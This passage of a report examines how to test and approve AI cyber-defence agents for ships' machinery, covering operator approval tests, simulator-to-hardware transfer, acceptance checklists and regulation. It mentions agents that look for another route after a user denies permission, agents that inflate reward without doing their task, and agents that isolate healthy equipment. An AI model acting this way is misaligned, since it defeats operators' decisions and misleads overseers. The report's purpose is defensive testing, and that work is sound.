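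4. Make some of the wrong recommendations wrong about the consequences, such as isolating a pump controller when the other pump is out of service. Make others wrong about the attack, such as isolating a console that has only raised a false alert.
5. Vary the order, so that practice and tiredness do not favour one kind of recommendation.
6. Record each answer, how long it took and which readings the engineer checked. Afterwards, ask for the reason.

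The test needs correct recommendations too, because otherwise an engineer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. The engineer's reasons matter because someone who rejects a wrong recommendation only to get rid of the message has not caught the error. The simulator should also keep running after a rejection to show what the agent does next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners use AI assistants, notes that these agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. If a defensive agent responds to a rejection by shutting off the whole network segment, the operator's decision is meaningless.

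A realistic test takes a lot of simulator time. Suppose 20 engineers each stand three four-hour watches, one with a wrong recommendation, one with a correct recommendation and one with neither. That takes 240 hours and produces only 20 answers of each kind. Giving each engineer ten recommendations in an afternoon would take much less time, but the engineers would realise what was being tested and would probably check more carefully than on a real watch.

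#### What 18 out of 20 means

Suppose the engineers catch 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 90 per cent. To find the lower end of the 95 per cent interval, the testers look for the true catch rate, p, at which a result this good or better would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025

The three terms are the chances of catching exactly 18, 19 and 20. Solving for p gives the lower end of the interval, about 0.68. The upper end, about 0.99, is the rate at which 18 or fewer catches would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. The interval therefore runs from roughly 68 to 99 per cent, so the engineers might miss anywhere from about one wrong recommendation in a hundred to almost one in three.

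Catching all 20 would still leave a lower limit of about 83 per cent. Catching 90 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 82 and 95 per cent. These calculations assume that the answers are independent. If four engineers each gave five answers, the uncertainty would be greater, because one careless engineer could account for several mistakes.

The total can also obscure a weakness in catching one kind of error. If half the wrong recommendations were wrong about the consequences and half about the attack, the 18 catches might include all ten errors about consequences but only eight about the attack. The interval for eight out of ten runs from 44 to 97 per cent, so the test would provide very little evidence about whether the engineers can spot a false diagnosis.

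Wrong rejections need a separate score. If the engineers reject three of the 20 correct recommendations, the rate is 15 per cent, with an interval from 3 to 38 per cent. That interval is wide enough to reverse the earlier act-or-ask calculation for a ship in a narrow channel. The most useful measure of response time is the share of answers that arrive before the deadline. The median can be two minutes, well within a six-minute limit, even if a quarter of the engineers take ten minutes. Unanswered requests should be counted separately, because their effect depends on whether the agent goes ahead without an answer.

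### Training and drills

For *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones of the University of Plymouth interviewed 76 people about how operators and automated systems should handle cyber incidents together. The interviewees came from across the autonomous shipping industry and included former ships' officers, deck cadets, regulators and security specialists. They discussed ships that operators control or supervise from a centre on shore. These ships may have nobody on board to check equipment such as a pump.

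The interviewees wanted operators to learn how to tell a cyber-attack from an ordinary system failure, which they said the industry currently finds difficult. They also thought operators should know enough terminology to talk to a cyber analyst. These opinions are informed, but they aren't evidence that such training works. Some interviewees suggested comparing how people with and without the training respond to an incident, and the simulator test would be a good way to do this.

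The laptop experiment gives a little indirect evidence that training helps people catch bad advice. Only one of six participants trusted the bad advice on screen locks, a familiar subject, while four of six trusted the bad advice to run several antivirus programs at once. But people who already know a subject may differ from people who have just taken a course. The *ContextBuddy* participants had a half-hour introduction, which was not enough for them to recognise false alarms in the full data.

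Training should also cover the agent's typical mistakes. If most false alerts come from maintenance, an engineer can learn to call the technician before approving anything. This is a much smaller task than learning to analyse network traffic, and engineers can practise it in the simulator.

The interviewees favoured running drills on simulators and as tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through an incident. Tabletop exercises are cheap and can show whether people know whom to call, but they give no practice in using the controls. The collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and a tanker in the Singapore Strait shows why that practice matters. According to Palbar Misas and colleagues, the crew believed they had lost steering and then mishandled the controls while transferring them. Although this was not a cyber-attack, a crew that takes manual control before an isolation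 has to make the same kind of transfer.

Tate and Cooke suggest training operators and AI agents together, so that people learn an agent's limits while the agent learns from their responses. This could make drills more useful, but developers would first have to remove the operators' mistakes from the agent's training data. Otherwise, the agent might learn that isolating a healthy pump is acceptable because an engineer once approved it by mistake.

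### A remote expert

Interviewees in the Plymouth study doubted that one person could be both a ship's operator and a cyber analyst. They wanted a maritime cyber security expert to work alongside the operators in the control centre. This would be a sensible way to share the decision, with the expert checking the diagnosis and the operator checking the consequences. For a crewed ship, the expert would usually have to work from shore.

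These opinions are the only evidence for using a remote expert, and the arrangement has weaknesses. An expert who sees only the agent's summary may repeat its mistake, so the expert also needs the underlying alerts and traffic. The connection may fail during an attack. One expert may also serve many ships, which works for occasional false alerts but not for an attack on the whole fleet. A company can test the arrangement by running some simulator watches with an expert on call and some without, plus a few in which the expert does not answer.

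### Fewer requests

Evidence about excessive approval requests comes mainly from people who use AI agents on their computers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with such agents. In 80 of them, approval was automatic, in some cases because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files.

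A defensive agent on a ship should need approval far less often, and reducing the machinery alarms that distract operators from its requests may help as much as reducing the requests. With fewer requests, each can contain more information. People took about twice as long to answer the fuller requests as the short description in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. That extra time is acceptable a few times a watch, but not hundreds of times.

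Fewer requests also give operators less practice, so drills become more important. Owners should not take a long run of approvals as proof that the agent deserves more authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working.

Designers could also make the engineer check something before the approval button works. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such features but did not test them. Asking engineers to decide before seeing the recommendation is unlikely to be enough, since participants in the study gave their own answer first and still abandoned many correct ones. A stricter check at the chilled water plant would require the engineer to enter the temperature from the local gauge and confirm whether anyone is working on the controller. This would take time, and engineers might learn to type 7°C without looking. Varying the gauge temperature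 in the simulator could reveal that habit.

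## Testing the agent from simulation to physical equipment

An engineer on watch may know that the ship cannot spare a pump, but can do little to check whether the agent is right about an attack. Confidence in the agent's diagnosis must therefore come mainly from tests before it goes aboard. These tests require thousands of attacks, some of which would damage machinery, so testers cannot run them all on a ship. They start in a simulator and move the agent to more realistic systems in stages. An agent that did well at one stage may do worse at the next because it learned to rely on something the simulator got wrong. Researchers call the differences between the training environment and the real system the sim-to-real gap.

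### From simulator to field trial

| Stage | What is real | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Nothing; rules and probabilities stand in for the ship | How the agent behaves over many thousands of episodes | Whether the rules match the ship |
| Emulator | Control software, operating systems and network traffic | Whether the agent's commands work and it can interpret real traffic | How the machinery reacts |
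| Proxy system | Controllers and network equipment like the ship's | Whether the agent copes with real devices and their delays | Effects on full-size machinery |
| Field trial | The ship or vehicle, with its crew | Whether everything works together in service | Rare failures, and attacks too dangerous to try |

When an agent isolates the PLC of a chilled water plant in a simulator such as IPMSRL, the program simply changes the PLC's status to "contained". On an emulator, a filter has to block traffic to a program that behaves like the PLC, so testers find out whether the command fails or also cuts off a neighbouring device. On a proxy with an actual PLC, they may discover that the PLC stops the pump when it no longer receives the sea water temperature. Only a trial at sea would show how fast the electronics warm up in the tropics with the plant under full load.

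The later stages are also much slower. The simulator that Le and Stadler built for their two-tank plant runs tens of thousands of training episodes in about an hour, while their emulator takes about 17 hours to run 20 episodes. A proxy is usually a single installation that somebody has to clean up after every attack. Testers therefore need the simulator to run large numbers of episodes, and use the later stages to find out how far to trust its results.

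### QinetiQ's evaluation of the ARCD agents

The ARCD programme had several environments of increasing realism. The PrimAITE simulator represents features such as connections and IP addresses, and QinetiQ (2024) announced its public release in February 2024. Imaginary Yak is an emulator that runs on containers and virtual machines. According to *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), PalisAIDE is the most realistic of the programme's own environments and uses virtual machines and hardware. The ARCHON software connects the same agent to either PrimAITE or PalisAIDE and collects data for the evaluators.

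QinetiQ describes a six-phase test process that repeats cycles of evaluation and improvement while updating an estimate of the main risks. It applied the process in the Demonstration Agent project, where it independently tested agents that ADSP, BMT and Frazer-Nash had built and trained. Separating development from testing is valuable, but QinetiQ also led the work on the test environments, so it had some interest in their looking realistic.

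The test network was a military communication network with two kinds of simulated attacker, a range of users and four mission objectives. QinetiQ scored the agents by how well the users could still meet those objectives. It compared normal operation with operation under attack, measured how far each agent restored the network, and checked whether the agent did harm when there was no attack.

The last comparison can change whether an agent appears worth having. In an invented example, users deliver 98 per cent of their messages on a normal day without the agent, but 95 per cent with it because it isolates some healthy machines. Under attack, they deliver 60 per cent without the agent and 90 per cent with it. The agent therefore gains 30 percentage points on a day with an attack and loses 3 on every other day, so it is worth having only if attacks occur on more than one day in 11.

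Mission scores also guard against an agent that learns to collect reward without completing its task. According to Frazer-Nash, Decision Lab built a tool for ARCD that identified agents whose average reward rose during training even though they were not learning to complete their task.

QinetiQ tested the best agent from PrimAITE in PalisAIDE. It found gaps caused by differences in how the two environments were set up, and concluded that more varied training could make agents more robust. QinetiQ reports no scores. Because it tested only one agent, the results don't show whether PrimAITE ranks agents in the right order, since the second-best agent might have lost less performance in PalisAIDE. Testing two or three agents there would have given some evidence on this.

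Other accounts of such transfers are similarly brief. ADSP had earlier moved agents from PrimAITE to Imaginary Yak, a step Frazer-Nash calls a milestone. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2025 NATO conference paper in which Short reports some success in moving an agent from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, though overcoming the differences between the two took significant engineering effort. None of these environments modelled a ship's machinery, so an agent that passed tests in them would still need separate tests on a control system.

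### The Royal Navy proxy system

For the next tests of its ship agents, BMT considered two physical systems, the Cyber-SHIP Lab at the University of Plymouth and Dstl's proxy of a Royal Navy platform management system. BMT chose the proxy because it was more representative of military equipment and focused on industrial control. BMT aimed to reach level 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, which means demonstrating a prototype in a realistic setting.

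In its newsletter, as the programme neared its end in March 2025, Frazer-Nash announced that the team had deployed its first trained response and recovery agents on the proxy. The company believed this was a world first for military industrial control systems. The newsletter does not report how many attacks the agents faced, what share they contained, how long they took or how many healthy devices they isolated. The announcement is good evidence that an agent trained in simulation can be connected to such equipment, but not that the agent defends it well. Much of the work took place at Porton Down because the work had a security classification, which may also limit what the team can publish.

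The agents connect to the proxy through "middleware", a layer of software that Dstl wrote and that reduces the sim-to-real gap. Such a layer has to turn the equipment's signals into the kind of input the agent was trained on, and the agent's choices into commands. A fault in it could make a good agent isolate the wrong device, so testers need to test the agent and the middleware together. They should also record what information the middleware leaves out. If it reduces a PLC's condition to "working" or "contained", for example, the agent cannot detect that the pump has stopped.

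As an intermediate step, Cambridge Consultants planned to run the convoy agents on the kind of computer a vehicle might carry, while still simulating the attacks. This can show whether the agents decide fast enough on modest hardware. The "cyber first aid" agent VIRA had reached field trials on a drone, but those trials provide little evidence of how an agent would perform on a ship's cooling system.

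### The gap on the two-tank plant

Le and Stadler measured how their agent performed outside the simulator. Their emulator ran each console, PLC and tank as a separate program on a shared network, using a common industrial protocol. The attacker carried out real network attacks, while other programs generated routine traffic and engineering work. Because the tanks were also software, the emulator reproduced the network much more realistically than the physical equipment.

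Le and Stadler ran the agent on the emulated plant for 20 episodes against each of three attackers. It did worse than in the simulator, but nearly as well as the policy with full knowledge of the attack. They plot the drop from the simulator results but don't state its size. They attribute it to the fact that the simulator only approximates the emulated plant and the agent learned its policy for the simulator.

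Some of the likely causes are simplifications in the simulator. In the simulator, the attacker and defender act at the same moment and resets are instant. On the emulator, a PLC gets a new network address when the agent resets it, and the consoles cannot reach it until they receive that address. The simulator also generates traffic from the attacker's action alone, so the agent's resets never affect the traffic it observes. On the emulator, resets probably do affect it, and the agent may mistake the effects of its last reset for a sign of the attacker.

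Developers could test these explanations by correcting one assumption at a time. They might add a realistic delay to resets, retrain the agent and measure the gap again. If the gap hardly changes, the missing delay was not the main problem. These tests would be more useful than a single overall figure, because developers would learn what to improve.

Even a small gap between the simulator and emulator results would be evidence only about the move from one to the other. The agent faced the same three attackers on the same network in both, and Le and Stadler did not study how it would handle other attackers.

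### How many episodes are enough

Twenty episodes are enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to rule out an occasional one. Le and Stadler measured total cost and did not count harmful actions, but their test length shows the difficulty. Let p be the chance that an agent does something harmful in an episode. The chance of 20 harmless episodes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, testers set this to 0.05:

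p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

A run of 20 episodes without harm to the machinery shows only that the agent's rate of harmful episodes is below about 14 per cent. An agent that harmed the machinery in one episode in eight would still have about a 7 per cent chance of completing all 20 without harm.

The same formula gives the number of harmless episodes needed to show that the rate is below any chosen limit.

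| Harmful episodes below | Harmless episodes needed | Time on the emulator |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20 | 17 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 2 days |
| 1% | 299 | 11 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 106 days |

Running ten copies of the emulator in parallel would cut the testing time from 106 days to 11, but a navy is unlikely to have ten proxies. One harmful episode during the test raises the number of episodes needed to meet the 0.1 per cent limit from about 3,000 to about 4,740. Testers should fix the number of episodes in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the agent seem safer than it is.

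One harmful episode in 1,000 may also be far too many for an agent that is always on. Each episode lasts 50 minutes, so a year of continuous operation contains about 10,500 of them, and the agent would harm the machinery about ten times a year. Most of that time would contain no attack, so the testers also need to know how the agent behaves when there is none. To show that it does harm less than once a year, they would need three years of ordinary operation without a harmful action.

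They could collect that evidence faster by letting the agent make recommendations on 12 ships for three months without carrying them out. Engineers could then judge which of the recommended actions would have done harm. This would miss problems that develop only after an action, such as the chilled water gradually warming over repeated restarts, so testing for those would still require a simulator that models the machinery.

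Testers can also concentrate on dangerous conditions. If one of a ship's two chilled water pumps is out of service 1 per cent of the time, 3,000 randomly chosen episodes would include only about 30 with a single working pump. Running 299 episodes in that condition is better. If the agent never isolates the working pump in them, it does so in less than 1 per cent of episodes in that condition, and in less than about 0.01 per cent of all episodes. This method covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, so testers must also run random tests.

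### Attackers the agent has not met

All these figures depend on attackers in service behaving like those in the test. For ARCD, BAE Systems examined what happens when they don't, by taking a finished defender, stopping it from learning and training a new attacker specifically to beat it. The drop in the defender's performance measures how exploitable it is. The winner of CAGE Challenge 2 did very well against the competition's scripted attackers but proved highly exploitable.

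A competition score against fixed attackers is therefore weak evidence of how a defender will do against an intruder who adapts. The trained attacker can practise thousands of times against an exact copy of the defender, which most real attackers can't do. But a navy that installs the same agent across a fleet has to consider that someone could steal a copy and practise against it. Testing with a trained attacker can also underestimate the danger, because a different attacker might find a weakness that this one missed.

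BAE Systems then reduced exploitability by training defenders against a growing collection of attackers. Each round adds an attacker trained to beat the existing defenders, and then a defender trained against a mixture of attackers. Game theory determines how often each attacker appears in the mixture. The method is slow because each new agent must play every opponent, and a follow-on project set out to speed it up. Testers should keep some attackers out of the collection so that the final test can use ones the defenders have not trained against.

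An attacker may also gain abilities that did not exist when the agent was trained. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) studied this on the CAGE 2 network in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*. They gave the attacker new ways to disrupt services and avoid detection. Since nobody knew the best way to use these abilities, they trained attackers to find it, then retrained the defenders against those attackers. The retrained defenders scored significantly better, let fewer attacks succeed and remained robust against the original attackers.

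The behaviour tree in the title is a branching set of tasks and checks that breaks a large goal into steps. Here it rewarded the attacker for progress through the stages of an attack. Potteiger and colleagues also describe earlier defenders, from 2024 and 2025, that used behaviour trees to switch between learned policies when the attacker's behaviour changed. An engineer could inspect the rules for switching more easily than a single neural network, but these defenders can only switch to policies they already have. With either approach, developers have to anticipate an attacker's new ability, or learn about it from an attack, before they can train against it.

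Human testers can try actions that the simulator doesn't include. For its first test of this kind, the ARCD programme planned a five-day exercise in which security specialists from Accenture would attack an agent built by the supplier Trustworthy AI. Five days is long enough to find weaknesses but far too short to estimate how often the agent fails.

### Networks that change

The ship's network can also change, for example when a refit adds consoles or a fault takes one offline. A standard PPO policy has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so it cannot run on a network with even one more device. Smaller changes can also matter. Potteiger and colleagues cite research in which listing the devices in a different order, or changing some of the links, made a defender perform significantly worse.

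Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, offer a way round this, called TERLA. It works in four steps:

1. A program turns the alerts into a graph of the network's devices.
2. A neural network condenses the graph, whatever its size, into 70 numbers.
3. A PPO policy uses those numbers to choose one of five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host".
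4. Another program uses the alerts to find a device that fits the description.

The policy always has 70 inputs and five actions, so the same agent can defend networks of different sizes. Dudman and Bull tested it for 100 episodes of 500 steps on CAGE Challenge 4, whose defended segments have up to 16 or 48 machines.

| Defender | Average score | Improvement on no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6,650 | – |
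| Random actions | −5,150 | 23% |
| Separate PPO agents | −2,825 | 58% |
| Separate TERLA agents | −2,773 | 58% |
| One TERLA agent used in every segment | −2,048 | 69% |

The TERLA agents also acted in only 6 to 7 per cent of steps, compared with about a third for plain PPO. Acting less often would be valuable on a ship. However, the single agent had trained on the same segments it later defended, so the test shows that one policy can handle several sizes of network, but not whether it can handle a network it was not trained on.

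The fourth step could also cause trouble on a ship, because if several devices fit the description equally well, TERLA picks the first on the list, which could be the controller of the only working pump. Re-imaging was the agents' most frequent active response, and the reward they trained on had no explicit penalty for it. Dudman and Bull note that the program could choose targets more carefully if it had more information. On a ship, that information should include which machines the crew can spare. Dudman and Bull recommend trying the agent first as an adviser on an emulated network with real detection software.

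In a harder test, Trustworthy AI trained agents on 60 network layouts and found that they could defend 20 others. GPT-4 had generated all 80 from prompts, so the new layouts may have resembled the old ones more closely than real networks resemble each other. The follow-on project connects the simulator to an emulator, where the agent acts through a commercial security product (Frazer-Nash, 2024), so the developers must train it on actions that a real tool can carry out.

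Other results were similar. In early tests by the Smith Institute, agents trained on a network of nine nodes won 88.4 per cent of episodes on one of 50. Potteiger and colleagues also describe 2026 work by King and colleagues, whose graph-based agent kept its performance on larger networks. Both results are encouraging for fleets whose ships all differ slightly, but neither came from a ship's control system. Adding a device to a ship may also create a new way to cause harm, which tests on larger office networks do not cover.

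### Faults in training environments

Many failures at later stages start with choices made in the simulator. Hicks and colleagues collected advice on avoiding these failures from a workshop of 25 specialists in November 2025. Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from how developers turn the problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. For example, an agent trained on a perfect copy of a ship's network would still perform poorly if its reward didn't account for stopped pumps.

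| Fault | What the agent may learn | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| "Magic" observations that no real sensor could supply | To depend on information it will not have at sea | Build observations from the output of real monitoring tools |
| Attackers that follow a fixed script | To beat that script | Vary the attackers and let some of them learn |
| Unrealistic users | To block normal work | Base user activity on real records |
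| Strict turns and instant actions | Timing that works only in the simulator | Let actions take time and overlap |
| Rewards with many hand-set weights | To earn points without protecting the system | Reward the real goal as directly as possible |

BMT's ship simulator models timing well, since actions take effect after a delay. But acting on a device unrealistically reveals its true state. On a ship, a technician might need hours to establish that a PLC is clean. An agent trained with this shortcut may return devices to service too soon.

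Time steps can also mislead an agent. CAGE Challenge 4 discards commands sent to an agent that is still carrying out an earlier action, so the agent may learn to associate results with actions that never happened. Dudman and Bull dealt with this by withholding new observations until the current action finished.

The simulator's actions also have to match what defenders can do. CAGE Challenge 2 had no action for isolating a machine, so agents trained on it could not learn containment. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) added isolating, reconnecting and patching, and found that a PPO agent learned about as well with the new actions as without them. In their version, isolation leaves the intruder's foothold in place, so the attack can resume if the agent reconnects the machine without cleaning it. However, isolating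 a machine in the operational subnet always carries a penalty of 0.5, whereas on a ship the harm depends on what else is out of service. Tholl and colleagues say that agents trained in such simulators are not in operational use, mainly because the simulators do not match real conditions.

To keep these faults manageable, Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with the smallest version of the problem that preserves its structure, and checking it against realistic equipment before adding detail. For a ship, that might be one console, one PLC and one pump. If the simulated pump keeps running when the PLC loses its network connection but the real pump stops, discovering this early wastes much less work than discovering it after training an agent for the whole ship.

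They also advise developers to train several agents from different random starting points, and to report what happened on the network as well as the average reward. This advice is mostly expert judgement, not the result of experiments comparing good and bad simulators, but it is more convincing because several of the faults have already appeared in the studies of ship, convoy and office-network agents.

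### An acceptance checklist

An agent's acceptance test needs separate scores for attacks stopped and harmful actions. For example, agent A might stop 97 attacks out of 100 but shut down the last working pump in four episodes, while agent B stops 91 and never shuts down the last pump. If testers add a point for each attack stopped and subtract one for each harmful episode, A wins by 93 to 91, although few chief engineers would choose it. Agent B's safety is also unproven, because 100 episodes without harm show only that its rate of harmful episodes is below about 3 per cent.

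Before testing starts, the ship's engineers should write down which actions by the agent count as harmful. This might include pushing a machine past a limit, isolating the last working unit in a group, interfering with a safety system, or leaving the crew unable to reverse an action in time. The definition should apply whether or not an attack is under way, since stopping an attack does not undo damage to an engine. The testers should then set a limit for each of the checklist's two columns and require the agent to meet both limits.

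| Test | Score for attacks stopped | Score for harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days, including maintenance and equipment faults | None, as there is no attack | Harmful actions per year of operation |
| Familiar attackers | Share stopped before they reach critical machinery | Share of episodes with a harmful action, with its upper 95% limit |
| Attackers kept out of training, and one trained to beat the agent | The same share, and how far it falls | The same share, including when the attacker fakes an attack to provoke a shutdown |
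| Missing, late and false alerts | Share stopped at each level of alert quality | Healthy machines stopped at each level |
| Devices added, removed or replaced | Share stopped without retraining | Actions on the wrong device |
| Backup equipment out of service | Share stopped without using up the remaining capacity | Times the agent disables the last working machine, over at least 299 episodes |
| The same scenarios on an emulator and a proxy | Difference from the simulator | Limits exceeded on physical equipment, and actions the crew could not reverse |
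| Agent or middleware fails halfway through a response | Whether the crew can continue the response | Machines left stopped or cut off |

Testers should run the whole checklist on the exact agent that will go aboard, with its action masks and middleware in place. They should repeat the simulator tests on several agents trained in the same way, to find out whether a good result was luck. They should also test the operators, but still count the agent's mistakes against it even if an engineer might catch them.

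## Approving the system for service and controlling later changes

After an agent passes its acceptance tests, someone with authority over the ship or plant must still approve it for service. As of December 2026, none of the main rules and guidance documents is specifically about learned responses to cyber-attacks on machinery, so owners have to work from texts on ship security, autonomous ships and AI in general.

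A merchant shipowner deals with a classification society, which surveys the ship against technical rules, and with the flag state's maritime administration. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) sets cyber requirements for the whole ship in *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), known as UR E26, and for the individual systems on board in *UR E27* (2023). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, includes a new code for autonomous ships in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). US-flagged ships must also follow the US Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025).

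The main text for the Royal Navy is JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Plant owners ashore can use the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, and some may also have duties under the EU's AI Act.

| Text | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
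| UR E26 and E27 | Yes, if the building contract dates from 1 July 2024 or later | Passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages, and some offshore units; optional guidance for warships | Whether an agent that acts counts as intrusion detection |
| US Coast Guard rule | Yes, since July 2025 | US-flagged vessels, offshore facilities and ports under US maritime security law | The rule's summary mentions neither automated nor learned responses |
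| IMO code | No | Cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions; not warships | Whether a defensive agent brings a crewed ship under the code |
| JSP 936 | Yes, inside the ministry | The ministry's development and use of AI | Its principles set no limit on needless isolations |
| CISA and partners' guidance | No | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Which containment actions can go ahead without a person |
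| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Not yet | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI; not purely military systems | Whether stopping a machine can be purely a cyber security function |

The Coast Guard rule requires a cyber security plan and a designated cyber security officer, according to MarineLink's *US Coast Guard Publishes Final Rule on Cybersecurity* (2025). An owner would presumably describe the agent in the plan and have the officer control changes to the agent.

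### Class rules and automatic isolation

A requirement in IACS E26 is the most direct obstacle to automatic mode on a new merchant ship. It allows intrusion detection software only if the software is passive and does "not activate protection functions that may affect the performance" of the system it monitors. An agent that automatically isolates a chilled water controller breaks this condition if the classification society treats the agent as part of intrusion detection.

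A supplier could argue that the agent is a separate response tool that receives alerts from a passive detector. This may fit the wording, but the controller loses its network connection either way. An agent that only gives advice avoids the problem. Approval mode is arguable, since a person decides whether to activate the protection. Suppliers would benefit from getting the society's interpretation in writing before they build the agent, because the society has to verify any intrusion detection system on board.

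Other parts of E26 make containment safer. The shipbuilder must divide the control systems into security zones, and the crew must be able to isolate a zone without losing the main functions of the systems inside it. Before delivery, the builder demonstrates this by disconnecting every network that crosses the zone's boundary. The local controls that international safety rules require must also work when all their network connections to other systems are cut. On BMT's simulated ship, by contrast, the local panels share switches with the consoles.

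Isolating a whole zone is a good first action to give an agent, because the builder has already documented and tested its effects. The test does not cover isolating one device within a zone. If the chilled water PLC gets its sea water temperature from another device in the same zone, cutting off the PLC alone could still stop the pump.

IACS also requires some automatic responses. When an incident stops a system from doing its job, the system must fall back to a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping safely or handing control to a person. The supplier and the shipbuilder must plan for this during design, and IACS notes that the right condition may differ between open sea and port. A learned agent could fit this arrangement if it decided when to fall back but could use only fallback states that the classification society had already approved.

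### Human oversight and fail-safe design

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and the UK's NCSC, issued the guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). They advise owners to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, which is a strong argument against letting one isolate a steering controller unsupervised.

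For fail-safe design, they recommend:

- a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control
- performance thresholds that trigger this
- procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI when it fails
- plans for attacks on the AI system itself.

The guidance gives little help with defensive agents. It mentions autonomous defence once, when describing business networks rather than the networks that run machinery. The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the OT network and give the AI no permanent way back in. Such designs suit an agent that only advises, but an agent that isolates controllers needs a route for its commands. Running the agent inside the OT network shortens that route, but an attacker who takes over the agent can still use it.

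The IMO adopted its code in May 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. Whether a ship falls under the code depends on whether the technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform. Extra automation alone is not enough. A defensive agent in approval mode on a crewed ship looks like ordinary automation, while one that isolates steering controllers by itself is closer to falling under the code. The flag administration would have to decide whether the code applies.

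On ships that fall under the code, the IMO expects the people in charge to be able to interpret the software's output, check its decisions and override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take over. A two-minute deadline for approving an isolation might not meet that standard. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version of the code by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

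### JSP 936 and the Royal Navy

E26 is optional for warships and the IMO code excludes them, so a naval agent depends mostly on the ministry's approval. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* lists the directive's principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The directive applies mainly to government, so suppliers will usually encounter its requirements through their contracts. The UK Defence Journal reports that each major defence organisation has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance.

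These principles give the navy a reason to ask for the evidence in the acceptance checklist, but somebody still has to choose the pass marks. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project with Dstl, explains that the second part of JSP 936, which contains the assessment toolkit, is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the ministry assesses the ethical risks. Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) examines the practical difficulties of implementing the directive.

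According to *Principles into Practice*, a training resource on military ethics, JSP 936 requires personnel who work with AI systems to be suitably qualified and to understand the systems' behaviour and limits. To meet this requirement, the engineer on watch would at least have to know which mistakes the agent tends to make, but need not become a cyber analyst.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

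Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override and stop them. One heading in the Act's high-risk list covers safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not ships' control systems.

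Recital 55, which explains this part of the list, excludes components intended solely for cyber security. The exclusion depends on what the supplier intends the software to do, not on how much harm a mistake could cause. An agent that only defends a waterworks against intruders is therefore probably exempt from the oversight duties, even though it can stop the pumps. Software that monitors water pressure, by contrast, is one of the recital's examples of a safety component.

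The word "solely" limits the exclusion. The Exalens product for manufacturers also tells users about system faults and machine failures, and a company that supplied a similar product to a waterworks would find it harder to rely on the exclusion. The same applies to an agent that also stops pumps to protect them from mechanical damage.

Suppliers do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*). The 2027 date covers the list that includes critical infrastructure (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has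 been published*). The Omnibus also clarified the Act's scope, so suppliers should check the amended definition of a safety component before relying on recital 55.

### Versions and logs

The owner accepts a specific version of the agent, which consists of the trained policy, the action masks, the rules on which actions need approval, the middleware, the settings of the alert source and the text of the messages. A change to any of these can change what happens to a pump. Engineers can record a digital fingerprint of each file and check it at every start-up. E26 already requires the owner to keep an up-to-date inventory of control software throughout the ship's life, and the agent's version belongs in it.

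For each decision, the log should contain:

- the time and the agent's version
- the alerts and readings it received, and its belief
- the action it chose, and any action that a mask or rule blocked
- the exact message the operator saw, the answer and the response time
- whether the command worked, and when somebody reversed it.

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity not shared with any person or ordinary machine. Otherwise an investigator could not tell whether the AI or an engineer isolated a pump.

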